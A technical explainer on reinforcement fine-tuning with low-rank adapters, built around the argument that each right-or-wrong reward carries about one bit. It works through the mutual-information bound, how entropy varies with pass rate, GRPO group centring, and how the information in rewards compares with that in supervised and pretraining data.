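# Bits per episode and the small adapters that reinforcement fine-tuning needs

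## Reinforcement fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and the one-bit argument

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model at a task. The model attempts the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the network on very large amounts of text. This first stage produces the base model, and any further training is called fine-tuning. Developers use reinforcement fine-tuning most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

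Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on, the adapter, which may have thousands of times fewer numbers to adjust. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), gives a reason why the adapter's small size need not limit learning in reinforcement fine-tuning. A score of right or wrong contains about one bit of information, so even a long training run gives the adapter little to store.

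### One problem, two ways of training

One grade-school word problem shows how reinforcement fine-tuning differs from the older, supervised kind. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems with worked solutions, 7,500 of them for training. In one training problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold in total. The worked solution halves 48 to get 24, adds 24 to 48, and ends with the answer, 72.

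Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats every token of that solution as a target. The training program feeds the model the problem and the solution's first few tokens, reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Then it moves on by one token. For a problem $x$ and a solution with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training maximizes

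$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A solution of fifty tokens therefore supplies fifty targets. The intermediate ones matter: when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to output the final answer alone, test performance fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Part of that gap probably arises because the model could no longer calculate step by step at test time, so it is not a clean measure of how much more a full solution teaches.

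For Natalia's problem, reinforcement fine-tuning needs only the final answer, 72, and not a worked solution. Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two end in 72, one reaches 144 by doubling 48 instead of halving it, and five go wrong in other ways. A checking program gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. Each answer, together with its reward, is one episode. The reward arrives only when the answer is complete, and it depends only on the final number. As Cobbe and colleagues noted of their own right-or-wrong labels, a solution can reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, and it then gets the same mark as a sound one.

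A policy gradient method turns these rewards into a change of the weights. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to write.) Ronald Williams published the basic version, REINFORCE, in 1992, and current methods, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes them, add refinements to the same update:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

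Here $\tau$ is a sampled answer, $R(\tau)$ its reward, $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability the model gives that answer, and $J$ the average reward, which training tries to raise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over sampled answers. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is a list with one entry per trainable weight, giving the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The reward is a single number that multiplies every entry in the list.

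With rewards of 0 and 1, only correct answers contribute to this formula, and training reinforces them. Most methods replace the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the mean reward of the group, 0.25 for Natalia's eight answers, the two correct answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. Training now also makes the wrong answers less likely, and the update becomes less noisy. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

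This comparison within a group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which in the example turns the advantages into about +1.73 and −0.58. It limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a second, trained model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the variant that uses an exact check, which gives 1 or 0. The one-bit argument is easiest to state for this variant.

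*DeepSeekMath* also gives a formula that covers both kinds of training, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by a coefficient. Under SFT, the text comes from a human-selected dataset and the coefficient is always 1. Under GRPO, the model generates the text, and when the answer is scored only at the end, the coefficient is the advantage, which is the same for every token of the answer. The token where the model wrongly doubled 48 and the harmless tokens around it all receive −0.58.

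### LoRA and its parameter count

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns converts a list of $d_{in}$ numbers into a list of $d_{out}$ numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze $W$ and to train two thin matrices beside it, $A$ with $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $B$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns. The adapted model uses

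$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant, which Thinking Machines Lab set to 32. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before the first update.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. The adapter can only move the layer's output along one direction, by an amount proportional to how strongly the input points in another. Training sets both directions.

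The matrix $W$ has $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$. For square matrices of width 4,096 and 12,288 (the width of OpenAI's GPT-3), the counts are as follows.

| Width | Entries in $W$ | Adapter, rank 1 | Adapter, rank 8 | Adapter, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8,192 (0.05%) | 65,536 (0.4%) | 2,097,152 (12.5%) |
| 12,288 | 150,994,944 | 24,576 (0.02%) | 196,608 (0.1%) | 6,291,456 (4.2%) |

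The saving is of the same order across a whole model. Thinking Machines Lab counted about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter that covers all weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights.

Hu and colleagues had already reported that rank 1 or 2 could be enough to adapt GPT-3 on supervised tasks, but this does not hold for every dataset size. When Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on larger instruction and reasoning datasets, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Schulman and his colleagues interpreted this as the adapters reaching their capacity, which raises the question of how much capacity a training run needs.

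### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The bit, the unit for measuring this, comes from communication engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages and credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit, and $N$ such devices store $N$ bits because together they have $2^N$ possible states. A person also gains one bit by learning how a fair coin landed.

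A biased coin yields less. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, news of heads is hardly news, and although tails would be a surprise, it seldom happens. Entropy is the average over both cases. For a coin with probability $p$ of heads it is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This gives 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$, and 0 bits for a coin with two heads. A right-or-wrong reward can be treated as a coin flip with $p$ equal to the pass rate, the probability that a sampled answer to the given problem is correct.

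Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and tells a listener the result, but misreports it one time in ten. Before the report, the listener lacks 1 bit of information about the toss. Afterwards the listener lacks 0.47 bits, because the report may be wrong, so the report has supplied 0.53 bits. A random answer would supply none. The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so no analysis of the report can yield more than 0.53 bits about the toss.

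### The argument

In reinforcement fine-tuning the unknown source is the reward function, the rule that determines which answers count as good. The model itself writes the answers, so the only thing that reaches the training process from outside is the score. Schulman's argument then runs:

1. The reward for one episode carries about one bit.
2. A run of $N$ episodes therefore delivers at most about $N$ bits.
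3. A small adapter can store more than $N$ bits.
4. Enough storage is enough for learning.

Conclusion: in reinforcement fine-tuning, small adapters match full fine-tuning.

Each premise can fail independently, so the following sections test them one at a time. Thinking Machines Lab counted the bits in a run on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems harder than GSM8K. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, or 320,000 episodes at one bit apiece. The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times as many parameters. Schulman and his colleagues made the same estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million episodes, and they predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. Comparing bits with parameters requires knowing how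 many bits one parameter can hold.

The article derives the one-bit figure from the data-processing inequality as an upper limit for policy gradient methods. Schulman and his colleagues note that other kinds of reinforcement learning could get more information from an episode, for instance by training the model to predict its observations as well as to earn reward. They also note that a model that never earns a reward learns nothing.

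The argument depends much more on the step from storage to learning. A count of bits can show that an adapter has room for everything the rewards convey, but not that training will find the right values for its parameters, or find them in as few episodes as full fine-tuning takes. An adapter with three million parameters would have enough room but still fail if it were attached to a part of the network with little effect on the answers. The article acknowledges early on that sufficient capacity "makes no guarantees regarding sample efficiency and compute efficiency". The support for this step comes from the company's experiments on mathematics problems, in which rank-1 adapters reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning.

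The argument soon spread into practice. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its widely used training library TRL, repeats the figure of about one bit per episode. It recommends ranks of 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning on datasets of any size, compared with 256 for supervised fine-tuning. A survey of the field, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), reports the information-theoretic reasoning as a possible explanation of why low ranks do so well. Neither gives its own derivation, so the figure still rests on the original article.

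Reinforcement fine-tuning can change a model's behavior a good deal. In Thinking Machines Lab's runs, both adapters and fully fine-tuned models began to backtrack and check their own work. The claim that the rewards carried few bits is also used to explain why a small change in the weights was enough to produce this, but the argument's four premises are about storage, not behavior. A single bit can switch a model between two very different ways of answering if the base model is already capable of both. Whether it is depends on pretraining, which the count of bits leaves out.

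## How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines Lab supports the argument's first premise, that each episode provides about one bit of information, with a short proof that treats an episode as a message about the reward function. The proof sets a maximum, and how close a real episode comes to it depends mostly on the pass rate. The proof fails if the model can learn about the reward function while it is still writing its answer.

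### The bound, line by line

Let $R$ stand for the unknown reward function. Let "history" stand for everything that has happened in training so far, including the current weights. For one episode, a policy gradient method computes the update

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

Here $S$ is the gradient for the sampled answer $\tau$, and Adv is its advantage. The quantity to bound is $I(G; R \mid \text{history})$, the number of bits that the update reveals about the reward function to someone who already knows the history. Thinking Machines Lab bounds it as follows:

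$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le I((S, \text{Adv}); R \mid \text{history}) = I(\text{Adv}; R \mid S, \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}).$$

The left inequality is the data-processing inequality. $G$ is the product of $S$ and Adv, so it cannot contain more information about $R$ than the pair does.

The equality in the middle removes $S$. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information in the pair is a sum:

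$$I((S, \text{Adv}); R \mid \text{history}) = I(S; R \mid \text{history}) + I(\text{Adv}; R \mid S, \text{history}).$$

The term $I(S; R \mid \text{history})$ is zero. $S$ depends only on the current weights and the sampled answer, which the model samples using its own probabilities and random numbers independent of $R$. A good model's answers agree with $R$ far more often than chance, but that agreement comes from the weights, which are already part of the history. The length of $S$, about three million entries for the rank-1 adapter, makes no difference, because multiplying a long list by one number does not add information about where the number came from.

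The inequality on the right holds because a signal cannot reveal more bits than it contains. In full, the information in the advantage is

$$I(\text{Adv}; R \mid S, \text{history}) = H(\text{Adv} \mid S, \text{history}) - H(\text{Adv} \mid R, S, \text{history}).$$

The subtracted term is the randomness left in the score once the reward function is known, such as the errors of an unreliable checker. Dropping that term, and ignoring any information the answer gives about its score, can only make the result larger, so $H(\text{Adv})$ is an upper limit. If the advantage can take at most $B$ different values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or one bit for two values, so a finely graded reward raises this limit.

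When the baseline is the mean reward of a group, one answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the others and can take more than two values. The bound still applies to the group as a whole. A group of $n$ answers with right-or-wrong rewards has $2^n$ possible reward patterns, so the combined update carries at most $n$ bits, or one per episode.

### From one episode to a whole run

The weights at the end of training depend on $R$ only through the updates, so they carry no more information about $R$ than the whole sequence of updates does. By the chain rule, the information in that sequence is a sum of one term per episode, each conditional on the episodes before it. Each term is at most one bit, so $N$ episodes provide at most $N$ bits.

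Schulman and his colleagues point to a precedent in the theory of optimization. Raginsky and Rakhlin, in *Information Complexity of Black-Box Convex Optimization* (2009), studied algorithms that try to minimize a function they cannot see. In each round $t$ the algorithm picks a point $X_t$, and an oracle, a device that knows the function, returns a possibly noisy answer $Y_t$, such as the function's value and slope at that point. Let $M$ be the position of the true function in a list of candidates, and $\hat{M}$ the candidate that best fits the algorithm's result after $T$ rounds. Raginsky and Rakhlin proved that

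$$I(M; \hat{M}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(M; Y_t \mid X^t, Y^{t-1}),$$

where $X^t$ means all points up to round $t$ and $Y^{t-1}$ all answers before it. Their proof considers what the point and the oracle's answer each contribute in a round. The point contributes nothing, because the algorithm computed it from earlier points and answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the sampled answer corresponds to the point and the checking program to the oracle, and $S$ drops out for the same reason. Raginsky and Rakhlin wrote about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easier to minimize than the objective of a language model, but this part of the proof does not use convexity.

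They used this calculation to find the minimum number of rounds an algorithm needs. To pick the right function from $N$ candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$, an algorithm must collect at least $(1-\delta)\log_2 N - 1$ bits. Dividing that by the most bits one answer can carry gives the minimum. In the one-bit argument, the number of episodes is known, and the same calculation gives the most that the weights could have learned about the reward function.

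One bit per episode is a loose upper bound for problems with a single correct answer. Natalia's eight answers contain at most seven different final numbers, because two of them end in 72. If the only unknown is the correct number, the eight rewards have at most eight possible outcomes, since either one of the seven numbers is right or none is. They therefore carry at most 3 bits instead of 8. In the run on MATH, the rewards for 32 answers to one problem can distinguish at most 33 outcomes, or about 5 bits. Over 10,000 problems the total is about 50,000 bits, less than a sixth of the 320,000 that Thinking Machines Lab counted. This smaller figure assumes that the checker looks only at the final answer and that the run visits each problem once.

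### Entropy at different pass rates

A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For each pass rate, the following table gives the information in a success, in a failure, and on average, and the total for a run of 320,000 episodes.

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode | Bits in 320,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
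| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 320,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 26,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 3,700 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the reward carries about a ninetieth of a bit. The information also declines as the pass rate approaches 1, and a pass rate of 0.99 gives the same 0.081 bits as a pass rate of 0.01. A model that has nearly mastered a problem therefore learns little from practicing it. Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010) found a similar "law of diminishing returns" in optimization in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, a longer version of their earlier paper. Each query gives the algorithm less information as it approaches the minimum. In their simplest example, a parabola with noisy measurements, halving the permitted error doubles the number of queries needed.

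A dataset's average pass rate can be a misleading guide to how much information each reward carries. Suppose a model's pass rate is 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.01 on the other half. The average is 0.5, but each episode carries only 0.081 bits. The same effect occurs within one problem. If half of the model's answers are visibly careful and pass nine times in ten, and the other half are careless and pass one time in ten, the pass rate is again 0.5. Anyone who knows this pattern and has read the answer can mostly predict the score, so the reward adds only 0.47 bits.

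Low pass rates are a practical problem for developers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, connects them to the growing use of "mid-training", which is further pretraining on text that resembles the behavior the developers want. The post argues that reinforcement learning receives very few bits if almost no sampled answers succeed, and that mid-training raises the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start.

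Errors in the checker reduce the information further, even though they can make the reward more varied. Suppose the checker misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. At a true pass rate of 0.01, about 11% of answers now receive a reward of 1, and the entropy of the reward rises from 0.08 to 0.49 bits. The formula $H(\text{Adv})$ counts all 0.49 bits, but 0.47 of them come from the checker's errors, and only about 0.025 concern which answers are correct.

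### Guessing a secret number

A guessing game illustrates the difference between the maximum and the usual amount of information in a reward. A program picks a secret number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and the model has to name it. Learning the number takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. One supervised example, containing the prompt and the right number, supplies all 6.64 bits.

In the reinforcement version the model guesses at random and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right guess, which happens one time in a hundred, also supplies 6.64 bits. A wrong guess only reduces the candidates from 100 to 99, which is worth 0.014 bits. The average is

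$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.066 + 0.014 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}.$$

The rare success supplies more than four-fifths of this average.

If every reward carried a full bit, a player could find any number from 1 to 100 in seven episodes by asking whether it is above 50 and continuing to halve the range. A guess gives less information because it only tests one number, such as 37. By Raginsky and Rakhlin's formula, a player needs at least 5.3 bits to be right 95% of the time, or six episodes at one bit each. A player who can only guess has to try about 95 numbers to be right that often.

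A policy gradient method extracts less information than this ideal player. A wrong guess has a reward of 0, so without a baseline the update is zero and the model does not rule out the number it tried. After a right guess, the update makes that number somewhat more likely, but the model usually has to guess it again several times before it answers reliably. The entropy of the reward measures how much a perfect learner could infer from it, and a model trained on a limited number of episodes may learn much less.

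Guessing loses less information when the model already favors some answers. A commenter on the website of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had written about the bits in each training sample, worked through a case with three possible answers to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Being told the right answer gives 1.49 bits on average, while sampling an answer and being told whether it is right gives 0.91. Another commenter explained that both kinds of feedback give the same information if the sampled answer is right, but if it is wrong, the reward only rules out that answer.

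### What group centring discards

Centring, which subtracts the group's mean reward, removes a little information. Thinking Machines Lab used it in its own runs. For example, take the smallest possible group, two answers at a pass rate of 0.5, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their gradients.

| Rewards | Probability | Advantages | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | +0.5, −0.5 | $0.5\,(S_1 - S_2)$ |
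| 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.5, +0.5 | $0.5\,(S_2 - S_1)$ |
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The rewards have four equally likely outcomes, which makes 2 bits. The update has only three, because two right answers and two wrong answers both produce zero. Zero occurs half the time and each of the other updates a quarter of the time, so the entropy is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}.$$

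Centring discards half a bit in this case, but the loss shrinks quickly as the group grows, because centring loses information only when all the answers pass or all fail. With eight answers at a pass rate of 0.5, that happens in one group out of 128, and centring discards an average of about 0.008 of the 8 bits.

Unanimous groups have a larger cost when the pass rate is low. With 32 answers and a pass rate of 0.01, all 32 are wrong in 72% of groups, and at 0.001 in 97%. None of these groups changes the weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives an exact formula for the update that GRPO makes from one group of $n$ answers, of which $k$ are correct:

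$$\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\,\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right).$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the correct answers and $\bar{s}_-$ is that of the incorrect ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.43 for Natalia's problem, where two of the eight answers are correct. Like the entropy, it is largest when half the answers are correct, with a maximum of 0.5, and falls to zero when all or none are. However, it measures the size of a step rather than an amount of information.

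*EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that unanimous groups are especially common early in training, on very hard tasks, and on tasks the model has already mastered. A GRPO variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements. This raises the information per episode used for training, but not per episode generated, because the model has already written the discarded answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that the model did worse when a larger share of problems had only wrong answers (a correlation of −0.86). This does not show that the lost updates hurt performance, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

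### When the answer depends on the reward function

The proof removes $S$ on the assumption that nothing the model reads while it writes its answer depends on the reward function. The assumption holds for a mathematics problem that the model solves in one go, but it can fail when the model uses tools.

Suppose that in the guessing game the model may make several guesses in one episode, and that after each guess the program replies "higher" or "lower". Seven guesses are now always enough. The episode still ends with a single reward of 1, but the transcript contains the secret number, because the replies depended on it. An update that makes this transcript more likely also makes the model more likely to name that number next time. The update can therefore convey all 6.64 bits, and the correct bound for this case is

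$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le I(S; R \mid \text{history}) + H(\text{Adv}).$$

The reward still determines whether any of this information reaches the weights. If the model finds the number in every episode of a group, all the advantages are zero and the update carries no information.

A coding agent is in a similar position if, before submitting a program, it can run the tests that determine its reward. The test results it reads during the episode may contain much more information about the reward function than the final score does. Counting one bit per episode would then underestimate how much training can teach. Thinking Machines Lab's published estimates for MATH do not have this problem, because the model only wrote an answer and received a score.

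Written feedback can have the same effect as test results. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes how to train a model to write prompts for another language model. The trained model receives both scores and critiques of its earlier failures, and its training converged in fewer than half the steps. The paper attributes the speedup to information in the critiques that a single score lacks. The experiments are consistent with this, but the paper assumes the difference in information and does not measure it.

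The bound also depends on the form $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$, which is specific to policy gradients. A model-based method also trains the model to predict its observations, which adds other terms to the update. In the guessing game, the model would be trained to predict each "higher" or "lower", and each reply could contribute up to one bit, even in an episode that ended without a reward.

### Other information in the weights

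The bound counts only bits about the reward function, but training also writes other information into the weights, which matters for an argument about storage. Suppose the model chooses 50 times between two equally likely continuations while writing an answer. The answer then contains 50 random bits, while its reward contains at most one. The gradient $S$ depends on all 50 choices, so the direction of the weight update is largely due to chance in sampling.

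Rewards assigned by coin toss isolate this effect. Such a reward has an entropy of one bit but carries no information about which answers are correct. In a plain policy gradient method, the updates average to zero over many samples because the average of $S$ over the model's own answers is zero. In a finite run they do not cancel completely, so the weights still change. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models trained on identical answers with identical random rewards changed by different amounts. When the prompts were random tokens, the outcome for a version of OLMo-2, an open language model, also depended strongly on whether the prompts came with a mathematics instruction.

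Some of these changes look like learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on a 500-problem test from MATH, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder competition.

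Researchers disagree about the reason. One possible explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update, strengthens habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the entropy of the model's output, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and explains them by how strong the starting model is.

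Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, the information in the reward mattered. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

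Thinking Machines Lab used Llama-3.1-8B rather than a Qwen model for its runs on GSM8K and MATH because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Its larger experiments, on the DeepMath dataset, used Qwen3-8B-base, so part of the improvement there may come from abilities the model already had.

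## How the information in rewards compares with that in supervised data

A right-or-wrong reward supplies far less information per token than a supervised target. The gap grows with answer length and reaches a factor of about a million for the longest tasks. Reinforcement fine-tuning still improves models quickly, so bits from the two sources probably differ in usefulness.

### Bits per token

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. A language model's vocabulary has some 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text, and Ord estimates that this leaves about 3 bits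 of information in the next token for most of pretraining.

He checks this against GPT-4, using rough figures of $10^{12}$ parameters, stored in about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his estimate. But the calculation treats every bit of the number format as usable storage, which weakens the evidence. Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only about 0.2 bits per token of its training text.

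To estimate the bits per token in reinforcement learning, Ord uses the length of known reasoning chains. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 version. An episode of more than 10,000 tokens with a single right-or-wrong reward gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Episodes are longer still for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including both input and output. Ord guesses that about a million of them would be output.

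Schulman and his colleagues estimate a smaller gap. They put supervised data at about 1 bit per token, based on the usual prediction loss, and assume answers of thousands of tokens, so reinforcement learning receives roughly a thousand times less information per token. They add that 1 bit per token is what it takes to memorize a dataset, and that generalizing from it takes less.

| Kind of training | Tokens per episode | Bits per token |
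|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | | about 3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | | about 1 |
| Reinforcement, shorter answers | 1,000 | at most 0.001 |
| Reinforcement, long reasoning | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement, agent tasks | 1,000,000 | at most 0.000001 |

Comparing information per token is roughly the same as comparing it per unit of compute, because both kinds of training run each token forwards and backwards through the network. The comparison makes reinforcement learning look slightly better than it is, because the network needs extra compute to generate its own answers one token at a time, whereas it can process all positions of a given text at once.

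Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than that in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful to the user than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Pretraining also rewards the model for predicting the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is of very little use.

### The effect of the pass rate

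Long episodes are only one of two reasons why rewards provide so little information per unit of compute. This information is the number of episodes run per unit of compute multiplied by the bits in each episode, and the bits per episode can be tiny even when episodes are short. If the guessing game used a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead of 100 numbers, each episode would still be only one token long. A supervised target would supply 16.6 bits, while the reward for a random guess would supply 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less.

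Low pass rates and long answers both reduce the information per token, and their effects multiply. At a pass rate of 0.01, a reward carries 0.081 bits, so an answer of 10,000 tokens yields about 0.000008 bits per token. That is some 370,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining.

How much of a training run falls in this low-information range depends on how one measures progress. If each tenfold gain in the pass rate, such as from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, takes about the same compute, rewards carry almost no information until near the end of the run. That assumption is doubtful, because the power laws found for pretraining relate compute to prediction error, and going from 90% to 99% correct may take as much compute as reaching 90%. On that scale, the low-information range is a smaller part of the run.

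Developers can keep rewards informative by giving the model harder problems as it improves, since a reward carries the most information when the model passes half the time. In games, a model that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time without this adjustment.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post with small experiments, compared the two kinds of training on a memorization task in which a label carries $\log n$ bits. Supervised training needed two episodes. Reinforcement learning needed about ten times as many at $n = 100$, and the number grew as $n^{0.89}$. This nearly linear growth fits the guessing game, where a wrong guess rules out only one candidate, better than it fits the one-bit figure that the post takes it to confirm. If each episode supplied a full bit, the number would grow only with $\log n$.

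Supervised data provides more information than rewards because someone else has already found the answers. If the model has to find correct answers by its own sampling, training only on those answers provides slightly less information per attempt than training on rewards, because it ignores the failed attempts.

### Why a few bits go a long way

A small experiment shows that rewards can improve a model considerably while carrying little information. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford University, Gernitis trained the open model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for 100 steps with 16 answers each. The 1,600 rewards contained at most 1,600 bits, the file size of 200 characters of plain text. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose from 37.5% to about 52%. At 3 bits per token, late pretraining supplies 1,600 bits in about a page of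 text, but one more page would hardly change a model's accuracy in mathematics.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman scores on Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and a program that was superhuman at Go could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers shift compute to reinforcement learning. He calls this a hypothesis, and it does not follow from the number of bits, which limits how much a model learns but not how widely the lesson applies. A habit of checking its work, for example, takes few bits to switch on and could help in every subject.

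Another explanation is that the bits in rewards and in supervised data are about different things. In the worked solution to Natalia's problem, most of the information in the tokens is about phrasing, such as whether the sentence begins with her name or whether it says "sold" or "has sold". Pretraining and SFT train the model on all of this. The reward depends only on whether the answer is 72, so each of the few bits it supplies is about the task. This would explain why gains come fast and stay close to the trained task. It would also explain why the base model has to be good already, since a few thousand bits about the task can select among things the model can do but cannot teach it a language.

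The bolder version of this explanation is speculative. It holds that pretraining reaches a level at which random variation between batches drowns out what is left to learn, and that a reward focused on one task raises the signal above this noise. The argument draws an analogy with lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) late in pretraining, which often makes the loss drop quickly. That drop shows that less noise can produce sudden gains, but not that reinforcement fine-tuning works the same way, and the argument includes no measurement of gradient noise in either pretraining or reinforcement fine-tuning. It also relies on the claim, made without data, that SFT on a model's own correct answers does worse than reinforcement learning.

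In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and ran SFT on the same model with them. On average the model had nothing to learn, because the answers came from its own distribution. Its score on an instruction-following test still fell at every practical learning rate. Lu suggests that any finite batch differs by chance from the model's full distribution, and that the effects of training on these differences add up. Targets at every token can therefore do harm when they contain no information about the task. Lu trained on all the sampled answers instead of only the good ones, so the experiment does not compare SFT on correct answers with reinforcement learning.

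### Separating signal from noise

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument more exactly in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They too argue that all the useful information is in the rewards, which provide at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits for a prompt with $k$ sampled answers, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of one reward. The model therefore sees more data than in SFT, which repeats the same solution in every pass through the dataset, but it receives less information.

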